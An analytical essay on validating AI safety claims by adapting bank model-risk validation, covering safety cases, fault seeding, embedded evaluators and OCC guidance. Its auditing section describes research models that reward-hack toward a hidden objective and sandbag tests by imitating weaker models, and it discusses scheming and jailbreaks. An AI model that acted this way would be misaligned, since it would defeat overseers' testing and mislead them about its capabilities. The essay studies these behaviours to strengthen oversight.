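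One reply is that engineers understand why a design decision makes an engine safer, while nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from engineering may not work for AI. UK AISI also presented its early safety cases as sketches, and said in 2024 that nobody could yet write a full one for much more advanced systems. Still, the critics are right about the weapon harm. If a model was never trained on the dangerous material, that is a reason to expect it to lack the capability, even if it can detect tests. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can't find every relevant page in such a large collection, so this evidence is incomplete.

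The requirement in British safety law that companies make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" transfers less well. It allows them to stop when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle partly because multiplying probability by severity doesn't work when the severity seems infinite. But the "risk owner" decides when to stop, and a developer shouldn't have that role, for the same reason that it shouldn't choose the tolerated rate.

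Greenblatt also doubts that companies will produce high-quality safety cases when it matters most. If a company builds, within four years, an AI system that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, he puts the chance that it can make a convincing case at under 20%. A convincing case would show that the risk of an existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime is below roughly 0.25%. The company would have to protect the model from the most capable state hackers and also rule out scheming, in which the model hides its real aims. Even if all the evidence on scheming looked good, Greenblatt could imagine still putting its probability at about 3%, so other evidence would have to reduce the risk by another factor of twelve. He expects companies to go ahead without such a case, because waiting for one could take years and they would lose their place in the market.

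Clymer is more optimistic and thinks developers could already give high assurance that their AI won't be misused for weapons, since Anthropic's safeguards withstood thousands of hours of skilled testing. But the longest of those tests only supports the claim that finding a way past the safeguards takes about 1,600 hours on average, and determined attackers could together spend more than that. Greenblatt seems closer to the truth about high standards, but a weaker safety case can still be useful if a reviewer explains where it falls short and somebody has to respond.

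### Working through a challenge

The challenger first restates the claim precisely enough that it could be shown to be false. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports specify which claim a test was designed to support, because the wording can change the conclusion. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold at a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe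 from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The validator then challenges the assumptions. When METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report, it objected to a staff survey about how much the models helped. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing may have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions badly. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but did not call the conclusion false. A validator should make the same distinction, because more evidence might rescue an unsupported claim but not a false one. In its March review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, METR (2026) found that the evidence was generally clearly represented.

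The challenger should then repeat the tests that the conclusion depends on most. Rerunning the developer's own test reveals mistakes in how the developer ran it. Writing new tasks for the same ability can also reveal mistakes in the test's design. Both require access to the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited written reasoning.

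After that, the challenger makes a rival estimate, preferably before seeing the developer's figures, since people tend to stay close to a number they have just read. For the weapon harm, the comparison might look like this, with the developer's invented figures from the earlier chain on the left.

| Step | Developer | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| People who seek help with a weapon, per year | 1,000 | 2,000 |
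| They get past the safeguards | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
| The help gets them past a difficulty that would have stopped them | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| They carry out an attack that kills more than 50 people | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 |
| Yearly chance of the harm | 0.1% | 2% |

The developer's and challenger's figures never differ by more than a factor of 2.5 on any step, yet the developer's total is well below the 1% limit and the challenger's is twice the limit. To see what drives the difference, the challenger substitutes its own figures for the developer's. Replacing any one raises the developer's total to at most 0.25%, replacing any two raises it to at most 0.5%, and replacing all but one can bring it to exactly 1%. A validator who changed only one input at a time would conclude that none of these disagreements threatened the claim.

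Finally, before new evidence arrives, both sides record what would change their minds. Suppose the developer expects 50 people a year to get past the safeguards, or about 12 in three months, and the challenger expects 200 a year, or 50 in three months. They could agree that more than 30 in the next three months would count against the developer's figures, and 30 or fewer would count against the challenger's. As long as monitoring catches nearly everyone who gets past, either result would be very surprising to the side it counts against. Without the agreement, the developer could dismiss a count of 45 as an unusual few months, and the challenger could dismiss a count of 15 by saying that attackers had learned to hide.

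The count tests only the first two rows of the table, and only together. If the developer's figure of 50 people a year turns out to be right, the challenger's total falls to 0.5%, and the remaining disagreement is about steps that neither side can observe.

### Planting faults for reviewers to find

If nobody can check the reviewers' conclusion, it helps to know how often they miss things. Software engineers have a method for this, called fault seeding. Somebody plants faults in a program, keeps the list secret and lets the reviewers search. If they find $s$ of the $S$ planted faults and also $n$ real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

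$$\hat{N} = n \times \frac{S}{s}.$$

Suppose reviewers find 16 of 20 planted faults and eight real ones. They seem to find 80% of faults, so there were probably about ten real ones, and they missed about two.

Someone could plant faults in a safety case by replacing a test result with one from an older version of the model, removing a kind of attacker from the list, or treating two safeguards as independent when the same disguise defeats both. The developer has to correct these faults before anyone relies on the document.

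The estimate of two remaining faults is rough. With only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, which would leave between roughly zero and six real faults. A bigger problem is that real faults are probably harder to find on average than planted ones, because somebody had to think of each planted fault, and the worst real fault may be one that nobody has thought of. If real faults are only half as easy to find, there were about 20 to begin with and 12 remain.

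The count also gives every fault the same weight, although one serious fault can make the whole case wrong. A validator may therefore care more about the chance of missing a serious fault. If reviewers find all 20 planted faults, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate is still 14%. To get that limit below 1%, they would have to find 299 planted faults without a miss, just as it would take 299 years without the harm to put a 1% limit on its annual probability. But planted faults don't hurt anyone, so reviewers could build up that record over many reviews.

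Two teams can also estimate how many faults remain without planting any. Suppose one team finds ten faults and the other finds eight, including four that the first team found. The second team has then found 40% of the first team's faults. If it has also found 40% of all faults, there are about 20 in total. The teams found 14 between them, so about six remain. This assumes that the teams search independently. If they share training and habits, they tend to find and miss the same faults, and the estimate is too low.

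### Auditing exercises

Researchers have used planted flaws to test people who examine AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring that guides a model's training. The model learned, for example, that the scoring favoured recipes with chocolate, and added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who knew nothing about the training investigated the model, and three worked out its hidden aim.

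The fourth team could only send the model queries, while the successful teams could also examine its internals and training data. That suggests access matters a lot, but four teams are too few to measure how much, and the teams may also have differed in skill. The training data also included documents that described the scoring errors, so a team that searched the data had a clue that might not exist for a real flaw.

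A harder exercise concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A validator can trust an inability argument only to the extent that sandbagging can be ruled out. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at AISI and elsewhere prepared five models, some of which sandbagged on certain tests, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Tests that only looked at the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

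For the weapon claim, these results suggest that a miss rate of one in ten is optimistic unless testers are allowed to train the model. Training may let them recover the ability even if they can't tell whether the model was hiding it, and the inability argument depends only on whether they can recover it. This reasoning still assumes that a flaw researchers planted resembles one that arises by accident.

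### Scoring reviewers' forecasts

Reviewers also make predictions, some of which can be checked within months. The Brier score is a simple way to grade them. It is the squared difference between the probability the reviewer gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a reviewer who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

For example, AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy. A reviewer who had given that prediction a 90% chance would score 0.81, and one who had given it 60% would score 0.36. A reviewer's score on one question is weak evidence of their judgment, but scores on a few dozen would show which reviewers are usually overconfident. For the weapon claim, reviewers could predict how many hours a new red team will need to get past the safeguards, or what proportion of a set of harmful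 queries the model will answer.

Roger Cooke, a risk analyst, developed a related method for experts who estimate quantities. The experts give ranges for several "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. About nine in ten of an expert's 90% ranges should contain the true value. If only five out of ten do, the expert has almost certainly made them too narrow, and the analyst gives that expert less weight on the questions nobody can check. Murray and colleagues could have used this method to weight the experts in their study of cyberattacks.

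A good forecasting score is weak evidence that a reviewer can estimate very low probabilities. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance when the true chance is 3%. There is still about a one in five chance that at most one event happens, which would be consistent with the reviewer's estimates. Skill at predicting how long a red team will take may also have little to do with skill at estimating how many people want to build a weapon. Scoring is therefore more useful for identifying reviewers to distrust than for identifying reviewers whose estimate of a catastrophe should decide a release.

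### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies. By November both companies had started, on different terms. The bank regulators' three requirements for effective challenge (competence, independence and influence) are a good way to judge these arrangements.

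METR, a nonprofit, is Anthropic's first evaluator with "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

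OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three other organisations.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Publishes without approval, but Anthropic can redact some information |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope, needs approval to publish |
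| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their safeguards | Six people for four months, approved staff contacts only |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

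METR has shown its competence by finding and explaining specific weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning in its reviews, but limited time and staff are a problem. Anthropic compared its arrangement with the supervisors who work permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people with an employee's access will spend most of their time keeping up with what employees write (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Krell sells security services, but the difference in staffing supports his point.

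Assessing the weapon harm also requires different expertise from studying AI agents. The most relevant evaluator in the table is SecureBio, which has some of the narrowest access and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader access and more freedom to publish after the review.

### Who pays, and who may talk to whom

An evaluator is less likely to be objective if its income depends on the company it evaluates. METR is funded by donations, and its *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies do give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

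Other arrangements leave the evaluator less independent. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already ran a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than \$5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which suggests it values its independence. Both AI companies choose their own evaluators, so even an unpaid evaluator knows the company may not invite it back.

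Conversations with staff matter because employees know about problems that no document mentions. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

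Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's promise, and he is right given these limits on access.

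Employees may also be afraid to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to contact third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would limit what evaluators can learn.

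### What readers can check after redaction

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out.

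Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster too (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That concern is reasonable, and it would apply even more strongly to the details of a weapon. But much of the evidence was open to several interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of it. Readers need to see the evidence to judge which interpretation is best.

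An evaluator could publish that it found 16 of 20 planted faults without revealing anything about the faults or the model. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's conclusion, but they would have a measure of how much trust it deserves.

### Whether an evaluator can stop a release

A bank's validator can refuse to approve a model, but the AI evaluators have less power. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can dispute a redaction in public. However, the rights Reuters lists cover only what METR sees and publishes, and none lets it delay a release. AISI is part of the British government but isn't a regulator. Companies give it early access by agreement, as OpenAI did with Astra, and it can't stop them from releasing a model.

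An evaluator can still influence a company by publishing its views. On 5 November 2026, METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic declared that its doubling threshold had been met and paused general releases. METR may have contributed to these decisions, but the order of events doesn't prove that it did, because McCandlish had already announced that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

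The law adds little to this. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies made a voluntary commitment to independent evaluations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to hire any. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But a lawsuit comes after the incidents, which is too late to prevent the weapon harm. To have a bank validator's standing, an evaluator would need the right to delay a release until the developer had answered its objections.

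## Whether bank-style validation still means anything here

In 2026, bank supervisors at first excluded AI systems that didn't fit their guidance on validation. About seven months later, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems that starts from the consequences of failure. The supervisors were thinking of banks and their customers, not of mass deaths, but starting from consequences also helps a validator who can't establish how likely a failure is.

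### What supervisors did in 2026

The April guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve, OCC and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as making payments. The agencies excluded them because they considered both new and changing quickly. A footnote leaves each bank to determine the right controls through its existing risk management. Even without the exclusion, the guidance wouldn't cover the weapon harm, because it defines model risk as adverse financial consequences, and a bank might lose no money in an attack its AI system helped cause.

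The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that rules for predictable statistical models didn't suit language models, but objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to confront the risks.

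Examiners kept asking about AI anyway. By June they were asking where banks used it in lending and sanctions checks and whether they had "kill switches", according to unnamed sources in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October they were also asking how banks limit and shut down autonomous agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

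On 4 November, the OCC published a partial replacement, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. The title is confusing because an executive order in September led US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which most researchers use for AI far more capable than people.

The OCC bases the framework on the principle that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an AI agent's failure or misuse increase, and that how advanced the technology is matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

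Several law firms have summarised the parts of the OCC's framework that matter most to a validator. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary, or if its behaviour changes when somebody updates the model or rewrites its instructions. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists red-teaming and the use of one language model to judge another as testing methods. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* adds that tests should allow for a system responding differently to similar prompts. Greenberg Traurig also reports that independent challenge may need to be more frequent or more thorough for systems that are highly autonomous, change rapidly or have serious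 consequences.

The OCC groups testing and independent challenge under "assurance", which means evidence that controls continue to work. Providing such evidence is a more modest aim than showing that the probability of a harm is below a limit, and a validator can make progress on it even when no harm has been observed.

The framework creates no new requirements, so a bank that departs from it hasn't broken a rule. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that examiners may still refer to it in upcoming examinations. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), since 2 November OCC and FDIC examiners have been able to formally require a bank to correct something only if they find an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. An examiner who worried only that a bank's AI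 might help somebody kill people would apparently have no grounds to require a correction.

In April the agencies also promised a joint request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future" (OCC). It had probably not appeared by mid-November, since Steptoe's account of the regulatory background at that time mentions the April guidance and a September framework from state bank supervisors, but no such request. The FDIC did publish its own request about how it examines banks' information technology, which covers threats from AI, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

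### Bank template, safety engineering or no release

Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. In his newsletter, Sultan Meghji similarly advises banks to put their riskier AI systems through their existing validation process, write down where it doesn't fit (for instance, because the bank didn't train the model), and add a control to make up for each gap. He thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a new category with its own committee and policy.

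The best reason to take this view seriously is that much of a validator's work never depended on outcomes. A validator can demand a precise claim, find a missing assumption or refuse to approve a system without having counted any failures. Banks do this for models of recessions that never happen. But when a bank can't test a model properly, it often compensates by holding extra capital, and capital can't make up for deaths. Harker and Meghji are writing about banks' own use of AI, where errors mostly cost money. They may well be right about that use, but their argument may not extend to the weapon harm.

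Safety engineers start from the harm and work back to the design. Feakins, Habli and Morgan want AI developers to adopt this method in full. Engineers are used to dealing with harms they hope never to observe, and some of their rules need no probability estimate, such as the rule that no single failure may bring down an aircraft.

For the weapon harm, engineering seems a better guide than banking to what evidence a developer should collect. But an attacker keeps trying new methods until one works, which isn't true of a physical failure such as a crack in metal. Aviation regulators could also check their early guesses against later accidents, and a developer can't rely on that for a harm that must never occur. The Nimrod inquiry found that engineers had treated their safety case as paperwork. Somebody with a bank validator's independence and power to refuse might have stopped them, so a validator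 could reasonably take the kind of evidence from engineering and the rules about who challenges it from banking.

A stricter view is that nobody can validate such a system, so nobody should use it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds a version of this view about future AI. It wants governments to halt superintelligence development, partly because it expects no second chance if the first attempt goes wrong. The same reasoning applies to the weapon harm. If only a catastrophe could prove the developer's claim wrong, and the people who would die have no say in the decision, the developer should not rely on that claim to release the model. British nuclear guidelines took a milder form of this position by not letting analysts assume that software was more reliable than anyone could show.

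Taken literally, the strict view would rule out even GPT-2, since nobody can prove that it will never contribute to a catastrophe. The view is much more persuasive for models such as Claude Mythos 5, which its developer treats as capable of helping with known weapons. Still, withholding such a model deprives the public of its benefits and may hardly reduce the risk if a competitor releases something similar, although every developer can say that about the others.

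### What the three components deliver without observed harm

Of the parts of bank-style validation, the review of conceptual soundness loses the least. The validator examines the argument for the claim, and can find that it has left out a way of getting the weapon or treated two safeguards as independent when the same disguised request gets past both. Either flaw is reason enough to reject the argument before release. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state a system's boundaries "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". A developer could do the same for a general model. A validator can try to disprove "the model will not discuss how to make these 40 substances", but not "the model is safe for public use".

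By examining the argument, validators can also establish some facts with near certainty, such as whether users can download the model or whether breaking one safeguard would be enough to get dangerous help. They can't establish a rate this way, because an argument can have the right structure and still contain a probability that is ten times too low.

Of the parts of bank-style validation, outcomes analysis loses the most value here, because the outcome it would measure must never happen. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post from a company that sells to banks, claims that outcomes analysis still works for AI agents if the bank compares what an agent did with what it should have done. This is a useful check on an agent with a written list of permitted actions, because the bank can count failures that hurt nobody. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC likewise accepts that activity outside a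 system's approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

But an agent might follow its instructions perfectly and still do damage because the person who wrote them overlooked something. For the weapon claim, a validator can compare forecasts with results for individual steps, such as how many people get past the safeguards or how long a red team needs. The later steps remain untested, so the validator shouldn't describe the whole claim as back-tested.

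Ongoing monitoring is more useful than it might seem, because it can shorten the time a weakness stays open. In the invented chain for the weapon harm, 50 people a year got past the safeguards, and each had a 1 in 50,000 chance of carrying out an attack. Suppose somebody publishes a new jailbreak and the number rises to 500 a year, or about ten a week. The chance of an attack by one of these people would be about 1% if nobody noticed the weakness for a year, but about 0.02% if the developer noticed and fixed it within a week.

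Monitoring only works if the developer can detect the rise and act on it. Even then, the ten people who got help in the first week still have it. If users have downloaded the model, the developer can't repair their copies. Monitoring also can't stop a single skilled attacker who needs only one afternoon.

### What a validation opinion can say

A validator who has worked through all three components can reach one of four conclusions.

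| Opinion | What the validator has found | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence supports the claim for the whole intended use | Release the system and monitor it |
| Approve with limits | The evidence supports the claim only for a narrower use | Release it within those limits, which somebody else enforces |
| Refuse | The evidence counts against the claim, or a serious flaw remains | Change the system or give up the intended use |
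| Report that the claim cannot be validated | The evidence can't show whether the claim is true or false | Nothing, until a decision-maker accepts the risk openly or forbids the use |

Refusing a system and reporting that its claim cannot be validated are different findings, even if the system stays unreleased in both cases. After a refusal, the developer can try to repair the flaw, but when the claim can't be validated, there may be nothing to repair, and more of the same evidence won't help. For the weapon claim, the validator might write, "Estimates of the yearly risk range from 0.1% to 2%. No available test can show which figure is closer to the truth, so I cannot validate the claim that the risk is below 1%."

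Everyone should agree in advance what happens if the validator reports that a system cannot be validated. If the developer's rule is to release unless the validator refuses, that report amounts to approval, and the validator may feel pressure to exaggerate small flaws to stop a release. If the rule is to hold the system back unless the validator approves, the developer has to persuade the decision-maker to accept an unmeasurable risk and take responsibility for it. The second rule is better when the harm is irreversible.

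The April guidance also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, for example to meet an urgent business need. The Federal Reserve and OCC then expect the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls.

This option would appeal to AI developers, who often have urgent business needs. But it depends on somebody finishing the validation. A bank might use a new credit model for six months while defaults come in. For the weapon claim, completing the failure-free record would take 299 years, so temporary permission would in effect be permanent. A validator who allows early use should accept only limits good enough to keep forever, and should set a date when the permission expires unless renewed.

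### A payment agent with a hard cap

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to pay suppliers' invoices. It would make 2,000 payments a day. The bank's payment system blocks any single payment above \$5,000 and stops the agent once it has sent \$1 million in a day. The agent can't change these caps because they are in separate software. (An instruction telling the agent not to exceed \$5,000 would not be a cap, since the agent might ignore it.)

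An autonomous payment agent is in the most critical of the OCC's four illustrative tiers, as listed by Crowell & Moring. It acts directly, and its payments are hard to reverse. Yet it is fairly easy to validate.

The agent makes small errors often enough for ordinary outcomes analysis to estimate their rate within a month. If it pays the wrong amount or the wrong supplier once in 1,000 payments, the bank will find about 60 errors in 30 days. From those 60 errors, the validator can estimate that the true rate is between about 0.08% and 0.13%, assuming the errors are independent. If the bank had claimed a rate of 0.05%, it would have expected 30 errors, and 60 would be almost impossible by chance.

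Those small errors are little help in estimating the chance of a disaster, such as a criminal taking over the agent and sending all the money to himself. But the validator doesn't need to know that chance, because a large bank could survive the loss even if it were certain to happen. The most it can lose is \$1 million in a day, or \$3 million if nobody notices over a long weekend. The bank could also start with a daily cap of \$100,000, process the remaining invoices by hand, and raise the cap after the first month. In that case, the April allowance for early use makes sense.

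The bank can also repair much of the damage. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC suggests identifying everyone affected by an AI error, assessing each person's harm, and having someone independent check that the bank has remedied it.

The validator should still check what the cap covers. If the bank runs 50 such agents on the same language model, each with its own cap, one flaw could cost \$50 million in a day. A single cap for all of them would prevent this. The American Banker article warns that when one agent's output becomes another's input, errors can spread through the whole process. A limit on payments also does not stop the agent from revealing confidential data, which would need a separate control.

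Having a person approve every payment would be less reliable than it sounds. At one minute each, 2,000 payments a day would take more than 33 hours, which is full-time work for over four employees. National Law Review notes that the OCC warns against approval that is little more than clicking a button. Carefully reviewing only the unusual payments would probably catch more errors.

### A general model that might help make a weapon

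A general language model has no equivalent of the \$5,000 cap. One answer may be enough for an attack, and the person who receives it can copy it and use it years later. The small errors don't help much to estimate the risk either, because a developer can count harmful answers in tests, but nobody can safely observe how often such an answer leads to an attack.

The OCC's tiers classify uses instead of models, so they don't settle the matter. Crowell & Moring's list puts tools that answer employees' general questions in the lowest-risk group, but the same language model could also run a public chatbot that somebody uses to plan an attack. Classifying by use makes sense for a bank, which decides what its tools are for and who can use them, but the developer of a public chatbot has approved almost every use in advance.

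If the developer applied the OCC's principle anyway, this model would need the strictest controls, since it could cause mass deaths, which nobody can reverse. But the developer couldn't use the principle to determine when the controls are strict enough. With the payment agent, a validator can compare the largest possible loss with what the bank can afford, but there is no acceptable number of deaths to use in the same way.

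On the evidence described so far, a validator couldn't approve the weapon claim for general release of a model that already knows enough to help. The validator would have to either report that the claim cannot be validated or approve a narrower use.

### Limiting consequences when nobody knows the probability

The payment agent shows how a validator can approve a system without a reliable estimate of how likely it is to fail. If a failure has an unknown probability $p$ and causes a loss of at most $L$, the expected loss is at most $pL$, which can't exceed $L$ because $p$ can't exceed 1. The validator can therefore assume the failure will happen and ask whether a loss of $L$ would be acceptable. If it would be, nobody has to estimate $p$.

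This needs a limit that holds whatever the AI does, and some uses of a general language model allow one. Suppose a shop uses a model only to choose which of 200 staff-written answers to show a customer. The model may contain a great deal of information about weapons, but none of it can reach the customer, and the validator can read all 200 answers in a day. Somebody still has to check that the software never shows anything else, but that is a much smaller job than estimating what millions of people could get out of the model.

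Most useful applications need the model to write freely, so the developer has to use weaker limits, such as giving access only to 500 researchers whose identity and employer it has checked. This lowers the probability of an attack, but a successful one would kill just as many people. A year without an attack still couldn't show that the probability is low enough. To keep the total below 1% a year, each researcher's chance of causing the harm would have to be below 1 in 50,000, and a clean year would support an upper bound of only about 1 in 170.

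The restriction does make the remaining questions easier to investigate. The validator can ask how the developer checked these 500 people, how easily someone could steal their accounts, and whether anyone reads their conversations, instead of guessing how many of several million strangers want a weapon. The developer can also keep the model on its own computers so it can withdraw access when something goes wrong.

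Controls outside the AI can also help. Companies that sell dangerous materials can check who is buying them, and hospitals can prepare for an attack. Better preparation comes closest to limiting the consequences of an attack, because it would reduce the number of deaths. But the developer doesn't run those companies or hospitals, and none of these measures guarantees a maximum number of deaths.

Limits can also change in stages. In 2024, Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the OCC, described three phases in banks' use of AI, in which it first informs human decisions, then works alongside people, and finally acts for them. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) quotes him as saying banks should have proper controls in place before "opening a gate" to the next phase. A bank could first let its payment agent prepare payments for staff to approve, then let it make small payments itself.

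For the payment agent, the errors at each stage help the bank decide about the next one. For the weapon harm, a year of good behaviour by 500 trusted researchers provides almost no evidence about what attackers would do with the same model. The validator should therefore require separate evidence for public release, however well the restricted stage has gone.
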